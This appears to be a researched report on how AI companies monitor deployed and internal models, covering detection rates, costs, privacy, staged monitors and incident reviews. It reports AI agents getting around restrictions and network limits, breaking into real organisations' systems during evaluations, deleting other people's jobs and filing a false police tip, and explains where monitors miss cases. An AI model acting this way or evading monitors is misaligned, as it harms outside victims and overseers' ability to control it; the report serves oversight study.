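OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. That is about 1.2 million of more than 800 million weekly users, according to the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*.

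| What the company measured | Rate | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Getting around restrictions (Anthropic) | under 0.01% | monitored completions |
| Clear dishonesty (Anthropic) | under 0.0002% | monitored completions |
| Trying to get past network limits (Anthropic) | about 0.05% | training episodes |
| Succeeding in getting past them (Anthropic) | about 0.01% | training episodes |
| Signs of suicidal planning or intent (OpenAI) | about 0.15% | weekly users |
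| Signs of suicidal thoughts or intent (OpenAI) | about 0.05% | messages |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania (OpenAI) | about 0.07% | weekly users |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania (OpenAI) | about 0.01% | messages |

The rate of incidents depends heavily on whether it is measured per completion or per session. A long coding session might contain 200 completions, and if each had an independent 0.01% chance of containing an attempt to get around a restriction, about 2% of such sessions would contain at least one. Readers can also infer little about severity from a percentage. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents in internal use of Mythos Preview, nearly all with earlier versions.

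For Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, Anthropic again reported attempts to get around safeguards or network limits in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. In September, it gave the same ceiling for Claude Fable 5.1 and put attempts to launch other agents with permission checks switched off below 0.001%. These ceilings make it hard to tell whether the models are improving, since the rate could fall from 0.009% to 0.001% and still be "under 0.01%". Anthropic thinks Fable 5.1 gets around restrictions less often than Mythos 5 did.

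All of Anthropic's figures also include only detected cases. If a monitor catches 70% of cases, the true rate is about 1.4 times the measured rate, and a behaviour it cannot recognise will have a measured rate of zero.

False positives cause the opposite error, which can be large when the thing measured is rare. If OpenAI's method wrongly flagged 0.05% of users, a third of the 0.15% it reported would be mistakes, or about 400,000 people. OpenAI says that small differences in measurement can change its estimates considerably, and that the estimates may change materially as its methods improve.

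OpenAI's numbers describe people in crisis, not harm caused by ChatGPT. Bad responses to these people are the harmful events, and they are rarer because a person in crisis may get a helpful answer. Bad responses are also hard to define. When clinicians judged whether responses to difficult mental health conversations were acceptable, they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. If experts disagree on about a quarter of the cases, nobody can measure the precision of a monitor for bad responses well.

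Incident databases have no denominator, so their totals can be very misleading. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* includes a case study of chatbots that encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicide or self-harm. A search of one public database found two such harms in 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Nearly all of the increase must come from three composite entries, one of which drew on an OpenAI statement about its users. The other nine entries for 2025 described individual cases or safety tests. The jump therefore reflects what people published and how the database counted it, and is almost no evidence about whether chatbots became more dangerous.

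### What false alarms do to reviewers

In the example with 10 million interactions a day, the first monitor alone raises about 10,000 flags a day, and 99.9% of them are false alarms. If each flag takes five minutes to review, the company needs about 104 people working eight-hour shifts. Each would review 96 flags a day and see a real one about every 12 working days.

Adding the second check reduces the work to about 108 flags a day, which one person could nearly get through. That person would see about seven real events a day. This is a much better job for a person, who would probably do it more carefully.

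Careless reviewing reduces the recall of the whole system. If reviewers wrongly dismiss 20% of correct flags, they confirm only 6.5 of the 8.1 real events that pass both checks. Wrong dismissals can also make a monitor look worse than it is, because staff record correct flags as false positives. The company might then tune the monitor to flag less, which would reduce recall further.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) reports that reviewers dismissed some correct flags as false positives, though in training rather than in deployment. An automated review flagged flawed training environments, the simulated tasks in which a model practises, and people then decided whether each flag was right. The company looked for these flaws because tasks that reward cheating can teach a model to cheat. By spring, according to the report, it was producing environments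 faster than its systems could vet them. The wrong dismissals left flawed environments in training for too long.

Anthropic does not give a reason for these dismissals, so fatigue is only a plausible guess. A low rate of real faults is unlikely to be the main cause. When the company froze changes for about a month from April to overhaul the system, it flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix for problems and reinstated them only after fixing them. With so many real faults, a reasonably accurate monitor should have raised many correct flags. Time pressure, unclear criteria or an environment owner's reluctance to lose a task could each lead people to dismiss flags wrongly, even when most flags are right.

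A company could measure the problem by planting known cases among the flags that go to reviewers, much as Anthropic did when it tested its software filter. In August, Anthropic said it was tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag and expected to improve the precision of its monitors. It probably needs to do both. Stricter criteria make each dismissal slower, so the same number of reviewers will clear fewer flags unless the monitors raise fewer false ones.

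## What does continuous monitoring cost?

In the worked example, we assumed that checking one interaction costs $0.002 and reviewing one flag costs $5. Companies have published enough about computing to test the first guess, but much less about what they spend on reviewers and engineers or how long users wait because of monitoring.

### Computing

Most monitors are AI models, so running them takes computing power. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tested classifiers that check users' requests and the model's answers for help with making weapons of mass destruction. The classifiers added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model and led it to refuse an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic.

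A year later, in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) described a staged successor that needs much less computing. Its first check is a probe, which adds very little computation because it reuses numbers the model has already computed while answering. The new design needed about a fortieth of the computing of a heavy classifier that read every exchange. Anthropic reported an overhead of about 1% and a refusal rate of 0.05% on ordinary traffic.

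Probes can also look for bad behaviour by the model itself. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect, in real time, when a model is cheating on a task to earn a reward in training.

Monitoring an agent for any kind of misconduct still adds far more than 1% to computing use. Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* reports OpenAI's estimate that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing used by the work it covers, though this varies a lot with the type of work. Anthropic's classifiers check a conversation for a few kinds of dangerous content, while OpenAI's monitors look for deception and unauthorised actions over long tasks, so they must also read the agent's reasoning and its tools' output.

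The 20% applies only to monitored work. If a company monitored a tenth of its computing, its total computing costs would rise by 2%. The sums can still be large. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI agents a day in October, at the prices customers pay. Monitoring all of that work would add $480 a day for that researcher, or about $120,000 over a working year. OpenAI's costs are presumably lower, but usage had risen 62% in a month, and the cost of monitoring would rise with it.

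The $0.002 in the worked example would add 20% to the cost of an interaction that costs one cent to run, which may be about right for a chatbot. At the same rate, a $5 agent session would cost $1 to monitor, or 500 times as much, although the agent would also have many more chances to do harm.

### OpenAI's four layers

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published on 29 October, describes a staged system with four layers, numbered from 0 to 3.

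Layer 0 is a set of activation probes that OpenAI tunes to catch as much as possible, even if that means more false alarms. The company also passes on a random 5% of unflagged traffic because it is still testing whether the probes can detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face* (2026).

Layer 1 is an AI reviewer, which reads the agent's recent activity with the same context the agent had when it acted.

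In layer 2, an investigating agent can read the monitored agent's whole history, look up the purpose of a test and run code in an isolated environment to examine the evidence. NDTV Profit describes two kinds of investigator. Security investigators look for incidents that someone may need to stop, such as unauthorised access to a system. Alignment investigators look for behaviour worth studying even if it poses no immediate danger.

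Layer 3 covers sensitive work, including evaluations, training runs and employees' use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Before the security investigator decides whether to alert a person, layer 3 compares the transcript with evidence from outside the conversation, such as network logs and records of earlier incidents. A network log, for example, can show a connection that the agent never mentioned. For other work, the layer 2 security investigator can alert people directly.

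OpenAI does not use the probes to screen internal Codex traffic or reinforcement learning runs (training in which a model learns from rewards) for the most advanced models. NDTV Profit attributes this to "the sensitivity of the probes", which is ambiguous. The probes may flag so much of this traffic that screening it first would save little, or OpenAI may not trust them to catch enough in its riskiest work. The second explanation is somewhat more likely, given OpenAI's doubts about unfamiliar misbehaviour.

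Skipping the first layer, the probes, makes monitoring much more expensive because the AI reviewer then has to read all traffic. Suppose the probes flag 2% of traffic and the reviewer adds 20% to the computing cost of whatever it reads (both figures are invented). The flagged traffic and the random sample together make up 6.9% of traffic, so reviewing them adds about 1.4% to the total computing cost. Without the probes, the reviewer adds the full 20%.

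Most of the reviewer's work in this example comes from the random sample, but the sample helps estimate how much the probes miss. If the reviewer finds three real problems in the 5%, there are probably about 60 in all the traffic that the probes passed. This estimate leaves out any problems the reviewer also misses.

Checking more often also costs more. For the traffic that skips the probes, the reviewer runs at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to free up space. OpenAI is moving towards checks no more than 30 minutes apart, so an eight-hour task would need at least 16 checks. The cost of each check depends on how much of the conversation the reviewer has to reread.

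A company can save money by using a weaker model as the monitor, but a weaker model may catch fewer cases. OpenAI found that monitors built on its GPT-5.6 Sol model caught significantly more cases than monitors built on two related models, Terra and Luna. Part of the difference arose because OpenAI had written the monitor's instructions for Sol.

Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026) reports that Anthropic's monitors are weaker models than the ones they monitor, and that they check only 0.2% of some traffic. Both practices save money, and at that sampling rate even a monitor that cost as much to run as the model itself would add only 0.2% to the computing bill. However, the lightly sampled traffic included the cybersecurity evaluations in which Claude models accessed real systems without authorisation.

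Developers may also have to make trade-offs to keep a model's reasoning readable. Penalising bad thoughts can teach a model to hide them, so OpenAI does not reduce the reward when a monitor flags something in training, and it keeps the flagged example in the training data. The company therefore gives up an obvious way to use what its monitors find. Rao and colleagues cite a prediction that developers may have to accept models that are slightly less capable, or more expensive to run, so that monitors can still interpret them. Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how large these trade-offs are.

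### Human review

Staff are the scarcest part of OpenAI's monitoring system. The most urgent alerts usually reach its security and training teams within 15 minutes, but only when paging is switched on. Diario TI reports that false alarms are too frequent to keep paging on around the clock for everything. Only alerts from the training of the most advanced models can page staff at night. Paging for other work runs during office hours, and it is off for internal Codex traffic.

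Having staff respond to alerts only during office hours saves a lot of staff time. There are 168 hours in a week, so keeping one person on duty at all times takes at least four full-time employees, and more once they take holidays. But if staff work from nine to five on weekdays, an alert raised at a random moment waits an average of about 15 hours for someone to arrive, and one raised on Friday evening could wait 64 hours. OpenAI is working on a safeguard that would pause the activity that triggered a critical alert if nobody dismissed the alert within 30 minutes. This would shorten the wait without a night shift, but each false alarm at night would stop work until someone could restart it.

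Even correct flags take time to sort. Google DeepMind had a prototype monitor review about a million tasks by coding agents, according to Diario TI. Most of the events it flagged came from misunderstandings or overeager agents and showed no hostile intent. Some of these events could still be harmful, such as an overeager agent deleting a database, so somebody has to decide which ones matter. If the monitor had flagged 0.1% of the tasks, reading them at five minutes each would have taken one person about two weeks.

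METR, an outside organization that evaluates AI models, found in an October review that human review at Anthropic was running days behind. None of the three companies appears to have disclosed how many people review alerts or what those reviewers cost, so the $5 per flag in the worked example is a guess.

### Delays and mistaken blocks

OpenAI's monitors in training work asynchronously, so training doesn't have to pause for checks or investigations. A blocking monitor makes the user wait for every check, and companies rarely publish how long these checks take. If each check took half a second, an agent that made 200 tool calls would finish 100 seconds later. Few people would mind this delay on an hour-long task, but half a second before every reply in a voice conversation would be annoying.

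Mistaken refusals are easier to quantify because Anthropic has published rates for them. Over a billion ordinary requests, the first Constitutional Classifiers would have caused about 3.8 million extra refusals, and their successor would cause about 500,000. These refusals probably mostly affect people whose legitimate work resembles what the classifiers are meant to block, such as chemistry teachers, who may find the product much less useful than the average refusal rate suggests.

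Small error rates also add up over a long task. Auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary tool calls early on. At that rate, a session with 200 calls would have a 55% chance of at least one wrongful block if the mistakes were independent. The agent can often find another way to do the work, so each block may do little harm.

In some products, OpenAI's monitoring of its most capable models can automatically pause a conversation and show the user what triggered the pause. OpenAI does not appear to have published how often these pauses are mistaken.

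### Engineering and upkeep

A monitor needs maintenance because the product it watches keeps changing. In March 2026, OpenAI said that less than 0.1% of its internal coding traffic was unmonitored, mainly in unusual or local setups, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand. Outside testers later found that about 10% of the Codex traffic that should have been monitored between May and July may have gone unchecked. The monitor had not reviewed the points where an agent condensed its earlier work.

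These figures may not cover exactly the same traffic, and the March figure may have been correct when OpenAI gave it. But coverage can evidently be much worse than a company believes. Anthropic had a similar fault, which left calls to subagents (helpers that an agent starts for part of a task) unreviewed until outside testing exposed it. Anthropic fixed the fault within 24 hours, so finding it probably took more work than fixing it.

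Rao and colleagues compiled a much longer list of obstacles in NIST AI 800-4, published in March 2026. They reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops in spring 2025 with about 200 outside experts and specialists from more than ten federal agencies. Their work shows what people who do monitoring find difficult, but it does not measure how common each difficulty is or what it costs to fix.

One obstacle is that an AI product's logs may be scattered across many machines and several outside services. Delays between machines can also make it impossible to capture what every agent was doing at a given moment. Scattered logs make OpenAI's layer 3 hard to copy. OpenAI can match a transcript to a network log because it controls both the model and the network when its own staff use Codex. A hospital that rents a model from one company and runs it on another company's servers might need records from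 both, plus its own, to do the same.

Sometimes the records needed for monitoring don't exist or can't legally be shared. Employees may use AI tools through personal accounts that their employer cannot see. When a business builds a product on a developer's model, the developer often does not know how people use the model unless the business monitors that use and shares what it learns. The business's activity logs may also contain personal data that it cannot legally share without consent.

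Workshop participants also described a shortage of qualified staff, with difficulty both hiring experts and training existing employees. One participant warned that an organisation without enough AI experts could end up with blind spots and too much confidence in its monitoring. Money alone may not solve this quickly, because such an organisation may not know what to look for.

Without accepted standards, companies often have to work out for themselves how to monitor their systems. Participants said it was often unclear what to measure, and that they couldn't build one monitoring tool for all their products because each calculated its metrics differently. The correct answers needed to check a monitor are often late, expensive or unavailable. Frequent updates from AI vendors add to the work, since staff have to check that they can still monitor each new feature. A small company with one AI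 product can't spread these costs over many customers as a large provider can.

Some participants doubted that companies would pay for monitoring at all. One pointed out that companies have no reason to pay extra for it unless customers ask for it. Others said that companies might avoid it because of its cost, particularly for long agent tasks.

### Privacy

A thorough monitor may need to read a lot. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI's internal coding monitor reads the full conversation, including the user's messages, the model's reasoning, and everything the agent's tools receive and return. People see only the interactions the monitor flags.

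Staged monitoring, in which software reads conversations before people do, removes much of the intrusion on privacy and saves time. In the earlier example with 10 million interactions a day, the second check cut the number of harmless conversations that people would read from about 10,000 a day to about 100.

Automated reading still requires storage, because an investigating agent can reconstruct a sequence of events only if someone has kept the earlier conversation. Stored conversations can leak, and a court may order a company to hand them over. Some customers avoid these risks with a zero-retention contract, under which the provider agrees not to keep their data after processing a request.

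OpenAI honours these contracts when it monitors outside use of its most capable models, although Diario TI notes that this can limit the context available to the monitor. A provider can still check a conversation while the model is answering, but if it keeps nothing, it cannot review the conversation later or notice that the same fault has affected many customers. For developers who build on its models, OpenAI monitors requests that use tools through one of its interfaces, but not requests through an older interface, Chat Completions.

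OpenAI also limits who reads outside customers' conversations. It does not routinely send flagged cases from its external monitoring to its own reviewers. Business customers can have alerts sent to their security teams instead, but they then have to pay for the reviewing. A bank probably has a security team that can do it, but a small software company may have nobody to read the alerts.

Aggregated analysis reveals less about individuals. Anthropic's Clio, one of the tools Rao and colleagues discuss, groups similar conversations and summarizes each group for analysts. Its developers describe a trade-off between privacy and detail. Each group must contain enough people to hide any one of them, so the method, like other overall statistics, suits widespread problems better than isolated ones. Clio also cannot establish a user's intent for certain, and intent often determines whether a request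 is harmful.

Removing names also protects privacy only partly. OpenAI removes identifying details from real conversations and has different models continue them to compare how the models behave. This works for testing because it doesn't matter who the user was. Investigating an incident is harder because the times and details of an agent's actions may identify the user even without a name. Investigators also need those details to warn the people affected.

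The strength of the privacy objection therefore depends on the harm. Aggregated data may be enough to find a common fault, and a blocking monitor can stop a dangerous command without storing the conversation. Monitoring conflicts most with privacy when the harm is rare and becomes clear only over several sessions, because finding it requires detailed records of many people who have done nothing wrong. If a customer's contract forbids those records, the provider may learn of such harm only when the customer reports it.

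## What has monitoring caught, and what has it missed?

Monitoring is worth the spending described in the last section only if it finds harm that people would otherwise miss or report much later. The most direct public comparison between monitoring and human reports seems to come from inside OpenAI.

### Monitoring against employee reports

IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) describes a monitor that, by March 2026, had spent five months checking employees' sessions with coding agents. It covered tens of millions of sessions and reviewed each within 30 minutes of its end. About 1,000 led to alerts of moderate severity, many from tests in which staff deliberately provoked bad behaviour. No real session reached the top severity level, which OpenAI reserves for conduct such as coherent scheming, where a model works towards a hidden goal. The monitor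 flagged every interaction that employees reported themselves, plus others that OpenAI thinks would probably have gone unnoticed.

Some of the extra cases that monitoring found were useful. In one session, an agent was refused access to something and tried several ways around the restriction before complying. OpenAI found that its own instructions had encouraged this and rewrote them, which made similar incidents less frequent but did not end them. An employee who received the finished work from such a session might never have checked how the agent produced it.

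The match with employee reports is weaker evidence than it sounds, because OpenAI does not appear to have published how many reports there were. If there were only five, a monitor with a recall of 55% would have a one in twenty chance of flagging them all. If there were 50, a monitor would need a recall of about 94% to have the same chance. It is also unclear whether a low-severity flag counted as a match. If it did, the monitor could have flagged a reported interaction without alerting anyone.

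The absence of top-level alerts is also hard to interpret. With no such alerts in 30 million sessions, the statistical rule of three would put the rate of behaviour that warrants one below one in 10 million, but only if the monitor would always detect it. OpenAI acknowledges that it cannot yet confidently measure how much the monitor misses in real traffic. In a separate test, the monitor caught every agent that tried to sabotage code changes, though OpenAI considers that test easier than real use in several respects. METR's October 2026 review found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring.

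### Estimating what both channels missed

When two channels look for the same events, the overlap between their findings gives an estimate of how many events both missed. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. To count the fish in a lake, they catch and mark some, release them, and later catch a second batch. If three-quarters of the second batch have marks, the first catch probably included about three-quarters of the fish in the lake.

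Suppose a monitor finds 200 harmful events, people report 20, and 15 events appear on both lists (all invented figures). The monitor found 15 of the 20 reported events, so its recall is about 75%. The estimated total is

*events found by the monitor × events reported / events on both lists = 200 × 20 / 15 ≈ 267*

| | Reported | Not reported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 15 | 185 | 200 |
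| Not flagged | 5 | about 62 | about 67 |
| Total | 20 | about 247 | about 267 |

The two channels together found 205 events, leaving an estimated 62 unseen. This estimate is rough because it relies on only 20 reports. The 95% confidence interval for the monitor's recall runs from about 51% to 91%, which puts the total number of events between about 220 and 390.

A larger problem is that the method assumes the two channels are independent, when both tend to catch the same obvious cases. Suppose there were 350 events, 50 obvious and 300 subtle. The monitor finds all the obvious ones and half the subtle ones, or 200 in total. People report ten of each kind. The monitor will have found all ten of the obvious reported events and about five of the subtle ones. The counts are again 200, 20 and 15, so the method again estimates 267 events and 75% recall, although the true recall is 57%.

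Applying the formula to each kind of event separately fixes the estimate in this example. It gives 50 × 10 / 10 = 50 for the obvious events and 150 × 10 / 5 = 300 for the subtle ones. In practice, a company would need enough reports of each kind and a way to tell the kinds apart that doesn't depend on the monitor's output. No such adjustment helps with harm that neither channel can detect, because those events don't change any count in the table.

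The formula can also give too high a total. This happens when users mostly report bad answers while the monitor mostly finds dangerous commands, because the lists then overlap very little.

OpenAI's overlap was complete, so the formula would put its monitor's recall at 100%. That could mean the monitor was excellent, or that employees reported only obvious cases. A company can get better evidence by creating cases whose answers it already knows. OpenAI has "auditor" agents that change tasks and environments to provoke rare failures, and this also lets it test whether its safeguards detect them. The result depends on how closely the provoked failures resemble real ones.

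### Harm that nobody reports

A company learns little about deliberate misuse by comparing a monitor with user reports, because people who misuse a model have no reason to report it. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic sent 15,079 reports about child sexual abuse material and exploitation to NCMEC, the US clearing house for such reports. Of these, 12,614 came from hash matching, which compares files with a list of known illegal images, and 2,018 came from a classifier that looks for new material. User complaints would have revealed few of these cases.

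About 84% of the reports therefore depended on someone having already identified the same image. Matching works well for these images because a copy of a known image is easy to recognise and illegal in every context. Most of the behaviour companies want to detect in agents is neither easy to recognise nor illegal in every context.

ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes attackers using a customer's stolen account or access key against that customer's own systems. Anthropic caught several of these attacks only by looking at many requests over time. The victims had a strong reason to report the attacks but may not have known about them.

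Enforcement counts are less informative. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 1.45 million banned accounts for the second half of 2025. That total shows that the company bans accounts on a large scale, but not how much harm the bans prevented or how many were mistakes.

### Anthropic's search for its own incidents

In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic checked whether its own models had done anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. The review started on 23 July and by the next day had found three incidents, across six runs, in which a Claude model broke into a real organisation's systems.

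The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises that required them to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden information. They were told they had no internet access, but they did because of a configuration mistake. In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional one and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran.

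The earliest of these incidents dated from April, so it had gone unnoticed for about three months. Neither routine monitoring nor victim reports had revealed the incidents, and the two victims Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything. Anthropic found the incidents after a report about another company's models prompted it to search records it already had. The search took about a day.

Anthropic's search of the transcripts also missed an incident. The company had used an AI agent for the search because it wanted to disclose quickly, and the agent overlooked a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff found these runs in August while gathering material for METR, and they included a January break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. A follow-up letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, listed questions that Anthropic had not fully answered, including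 whether the company could affirm that the three incidents were the only ones.

Anthropic then widened the search to the 481 million transcripts, including training runs and tests unrelated to cybersecurity. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. The search found the four known incidents again and nothing else as severe.

This is fairly good evidence that Anthropic's records contain few other break-ins of the same kind. The search found all four known incidents, but that result is consistent with a recall as low as 47%, and its designers already knew what those incidents looked like. Harm that left no sign of internet access would not have reached the second stage of the search.

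Before July, Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests live but generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts afterwards. It sampled much of this traffic at a rate of 0.2%. At that rate, if a run made 100 model calls after its first harmful action, there would be only an 18% chance that the sample included at least one of them.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) challenges Anthropic's argument that its monitoring would reveal a seriously misaligned model. Anthropic did not notice these break-ins until a competitor's disclosure led it to look, so thezvi doubts that it would notice something worse. This objection is strong for rare behaviour in thinly sampled traffic, but weaker for behaviour that shows up everywhere.

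### Which monitors would have caught them

Anthropic later ran several of its monitors on transcripts of the first three incidents, with these results:

| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New live blocking monitors | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Classifiers for cyber misuse | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Auto mode | Denied 66% of actions | Denied 55% | Denied 7% |
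| Offline transcript monitor | Probably missed (about 1% of actions flagged) | Caught (about 50% flagged) | Caught, after the model described the harm |

The top row is the least surprising, because Anthropic built those monitors after the incidents to stop this kind of behaviour. The cyber classifiers are older, but they mostly detect hacking, authorised or not. They were triggered near the start of each transcript by the instructions for a hacking exercise. Anthropic does not use them in cybersecurity tests because they would flag so much legitimate work. If they had flagged all 141,006 runs in the first review, only about one flag in 23,500 would have been for a run with a break-in.

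Auto mode would have stopped or redirected two of the three attacks. It performed badly on the third, in which an internal research model broke into a company's web application, possibly because the attack looked like an ordinary exercise, which auto mode is instructed to allow. In a few reruns that started from the point of a block, Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real target, while Mythos 5 often tried similar actions and was blocked again.

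The offline monitor's results are the most informative, because Anthropic built it to detect sabotage and unusually reckless behaviour and had not tuned it to these cases. In the Mythos 5 transcript, the model wrote in its reasoning that everything around it was a simulation, and the monitor treated this as true. It flagged about 1% of the model's actions. A similar monitor had flagged ordinary internal traffic at about the same rate in April, so the incident would hardly have stood out. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the user's messages, the tool calls and their results, the flag rate rose to about 50%.

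For the internal research model, the reasoning had the opposite effect. That model eventually wrote in its reasoning that its target was real, then stopped. The monitor flagged this reasoning but none of the user's messages, tool calls or results, so it would probably have missed the incident if the model had not written it down. A company could run the monitor twice, with and without the reasoning, and investigate if either run raised a flag. This would have caught all three attacks, but it would require more computing and produce more false alarms.

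Anthropic's staff made much the same mistake as the monitor. In July, they concluded from the written reasoning that the models had believed they were in a simulation, and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. The company withdrew that account after further experiments, and now thinks the models read the evidence in a biased way and were reckless. A better monitor would have flagged the break-ins sooner, but staff would still have needed weeks to understand them.

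Three incidents are too few to rank the monitors. Replaying transcripts also can't show what a blocked agent would try next or how people would respond to the alert. But the tests show that the existing offline monitor could have found at least one of the attacks months earlier if Anthropic had run it on every transcript, so limited coverage was a large part of the failure.

### Traffic that nobody was checking

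A much larger gap in coverage involved Anthropic's contractors. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that, from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's classifiers for biological weapons blocked nothing on the platforms where outside workers talk to Claude models and rate the answers. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced about 133 million exchanges.

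The cause was a setting meant only for internal use, which switched off both the blocking and the record of what the classifiers would have flagged. A dashboard counting flags would therefore have shown none, just as it would if there had been no misuse. User reports could not have replaced that record, because a contractor seeking help with a weapon would have no reason to report receiving it.

Anthropic still had the conversations, so it could search them later. It had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message the contractors sent, and the model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from people paid to test the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the test transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

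This result is reassuring, but it depends on the recall of the later search. If Anthropic knows how many transcripts from the safeguard tests contained dangerous requests, the share of those that Sonnet 5 marked would give a rough estimate of its recall. The company considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short. It now considers similar undiscovered problems more likely, and it has raised its estimate of the risk its models posed in February from "very low" to "low".

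Two other failures came to light without monitoring. In one, Anthropic was not monitoring an employee's use of AI when the employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. A helper the agent had started then deleted many jobs belonging to other people. According to ai.rud.is, people found out only because of the deletion. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it has no monitoring record to confirm this.

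In the other case, a few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain a key that gave them access to models outside their assigned work, including Claude Mythos Preview. The access lasted several weeks, until an outsider tipped off Anthropic in April 2026. The company contained the problem within 90 minutes. The response worked well once the report arrived, but nearly all of the delay came before it.

### Detection without effective action

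Sometimes monitoring detects a problem and the harm happens anyway. DW reports that on 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and stepbrother, then five children and a teacher at a local school, and then herself. OpenAI had detected and banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described what happened in a letter to Canada's AI minister. An automated system detected the account, and human reviewers then considered whether it had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. They banned the account in June 2025 but did not report it to the police, because they saw no credible and imminent planning. The Standard, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that about a dozen employees had debated what to do.

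The ban did not keep her off ChatGPT either. She had used a second account, which OpenAI's system for spotting returning offenders missed. The company discovered it only after her name became public.

In the formula from section 2, recall counts every detected event as one that the company can cut short. This overstates the benefit of monitoring if staff do not act, or if their action leaves the danger in place. If a monitor catches 70% of cases and staff respond effectively to half of those, they prevent harm in only 35% of all cases. Banning the account limited what she could do with ChatGPT, but the danger was to people who had nothing to do with the product.

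OpenAI had reasons for setting a high threshold for referring accounts to police. CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026) reports the company's concern that an unannounced police visit can be distressing and that referrals raise privacy problems. Attacks like the one in Tumbler Ridge are so rare that a lower threshold would send police to many people who would never have hurt anyone. In The Straits Times' *OpenAI's ban of Canada school shooter's account raises scrutiny*, Cynthia Khoo, a technology and human rights lawyer, warns against turning AI companies into a private surveillance wing of the police. Tracy Vaillancourt, who studies youth violence prevention at the University of Ottawa, calls the decision not to refer the account a missed opportunity but accepts that privacy is hard to protect.

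Nobody can know whether a referral would have prevented the attack. The police already knew about her mental health problems and had once removed guns from the home, but the guns were later returned. A report from OpenAI might have changed how the police saw the case or added little to what they already knew.

The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026) covers a magazine's allegation that the chatbot had vividly discussed a classroom shooting with the attacker. The magazine did not describe its sources. If the allegation is true, a blocking monitor could have stopped those answers without anyone having to decide whether to call the police.

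OpenAI has since made its referral criteria more flexible, so a user no longer needs to have discussed the target, means and timing of an attack to be referred. O'Leary wrote that the company would refer the same account if it discovered the account today. To judge whether the new criteria are better, outsiders would need to know how many more people OpenAI now refers and how many of them turn out to be dangerous.

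## What do incident reports find, and how late?

Incident reports depend on people passing on what they know, and usually on outsiders noticing the harm. In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI detected a dangerous user and told nobody outside the company. Reporting works well when the damage is obvious and the victim knows which product caused it. The founder of PocketOS, for example, was posting about the deleted database the next day. But in several of the best-documented cases from 2026, an AI agent misbehaved on somebody else's website and the website's owner did not notice.

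### From the harm to someone who can act

Before an incident report can lead to action, someone has to notice the harm, connect it with an AI system, know where to report it and be willing to do so. The recipient then has to read the report and act on it. If half of the remaining cases got through each of these five steps (an invented figure), only about 3% of harmful events would lead to action. If a well-known reporting website ensured that everyone knew where to report, the share would double to about 6%, but harm that nobody notices would still go unreported.

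Safeguards that make an incident harmless can also hide it. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) reports that the police found the false homicide tip in their records only after Anthropic told them about it. The website had marked the tip as spam and had not forwarded it, which protected the investigation but also meant that no detective read the tip and questioned its source.

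A detective who had read the fake police tip might have blamed a human prankster rather than an AI. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*, the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, and left the name and contact fields blank. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga recommends that businesses give each of their agents its own short-lived credential. That would help a business trace its own agents, but an outsider's agent can fill in a public web form without such a credential.

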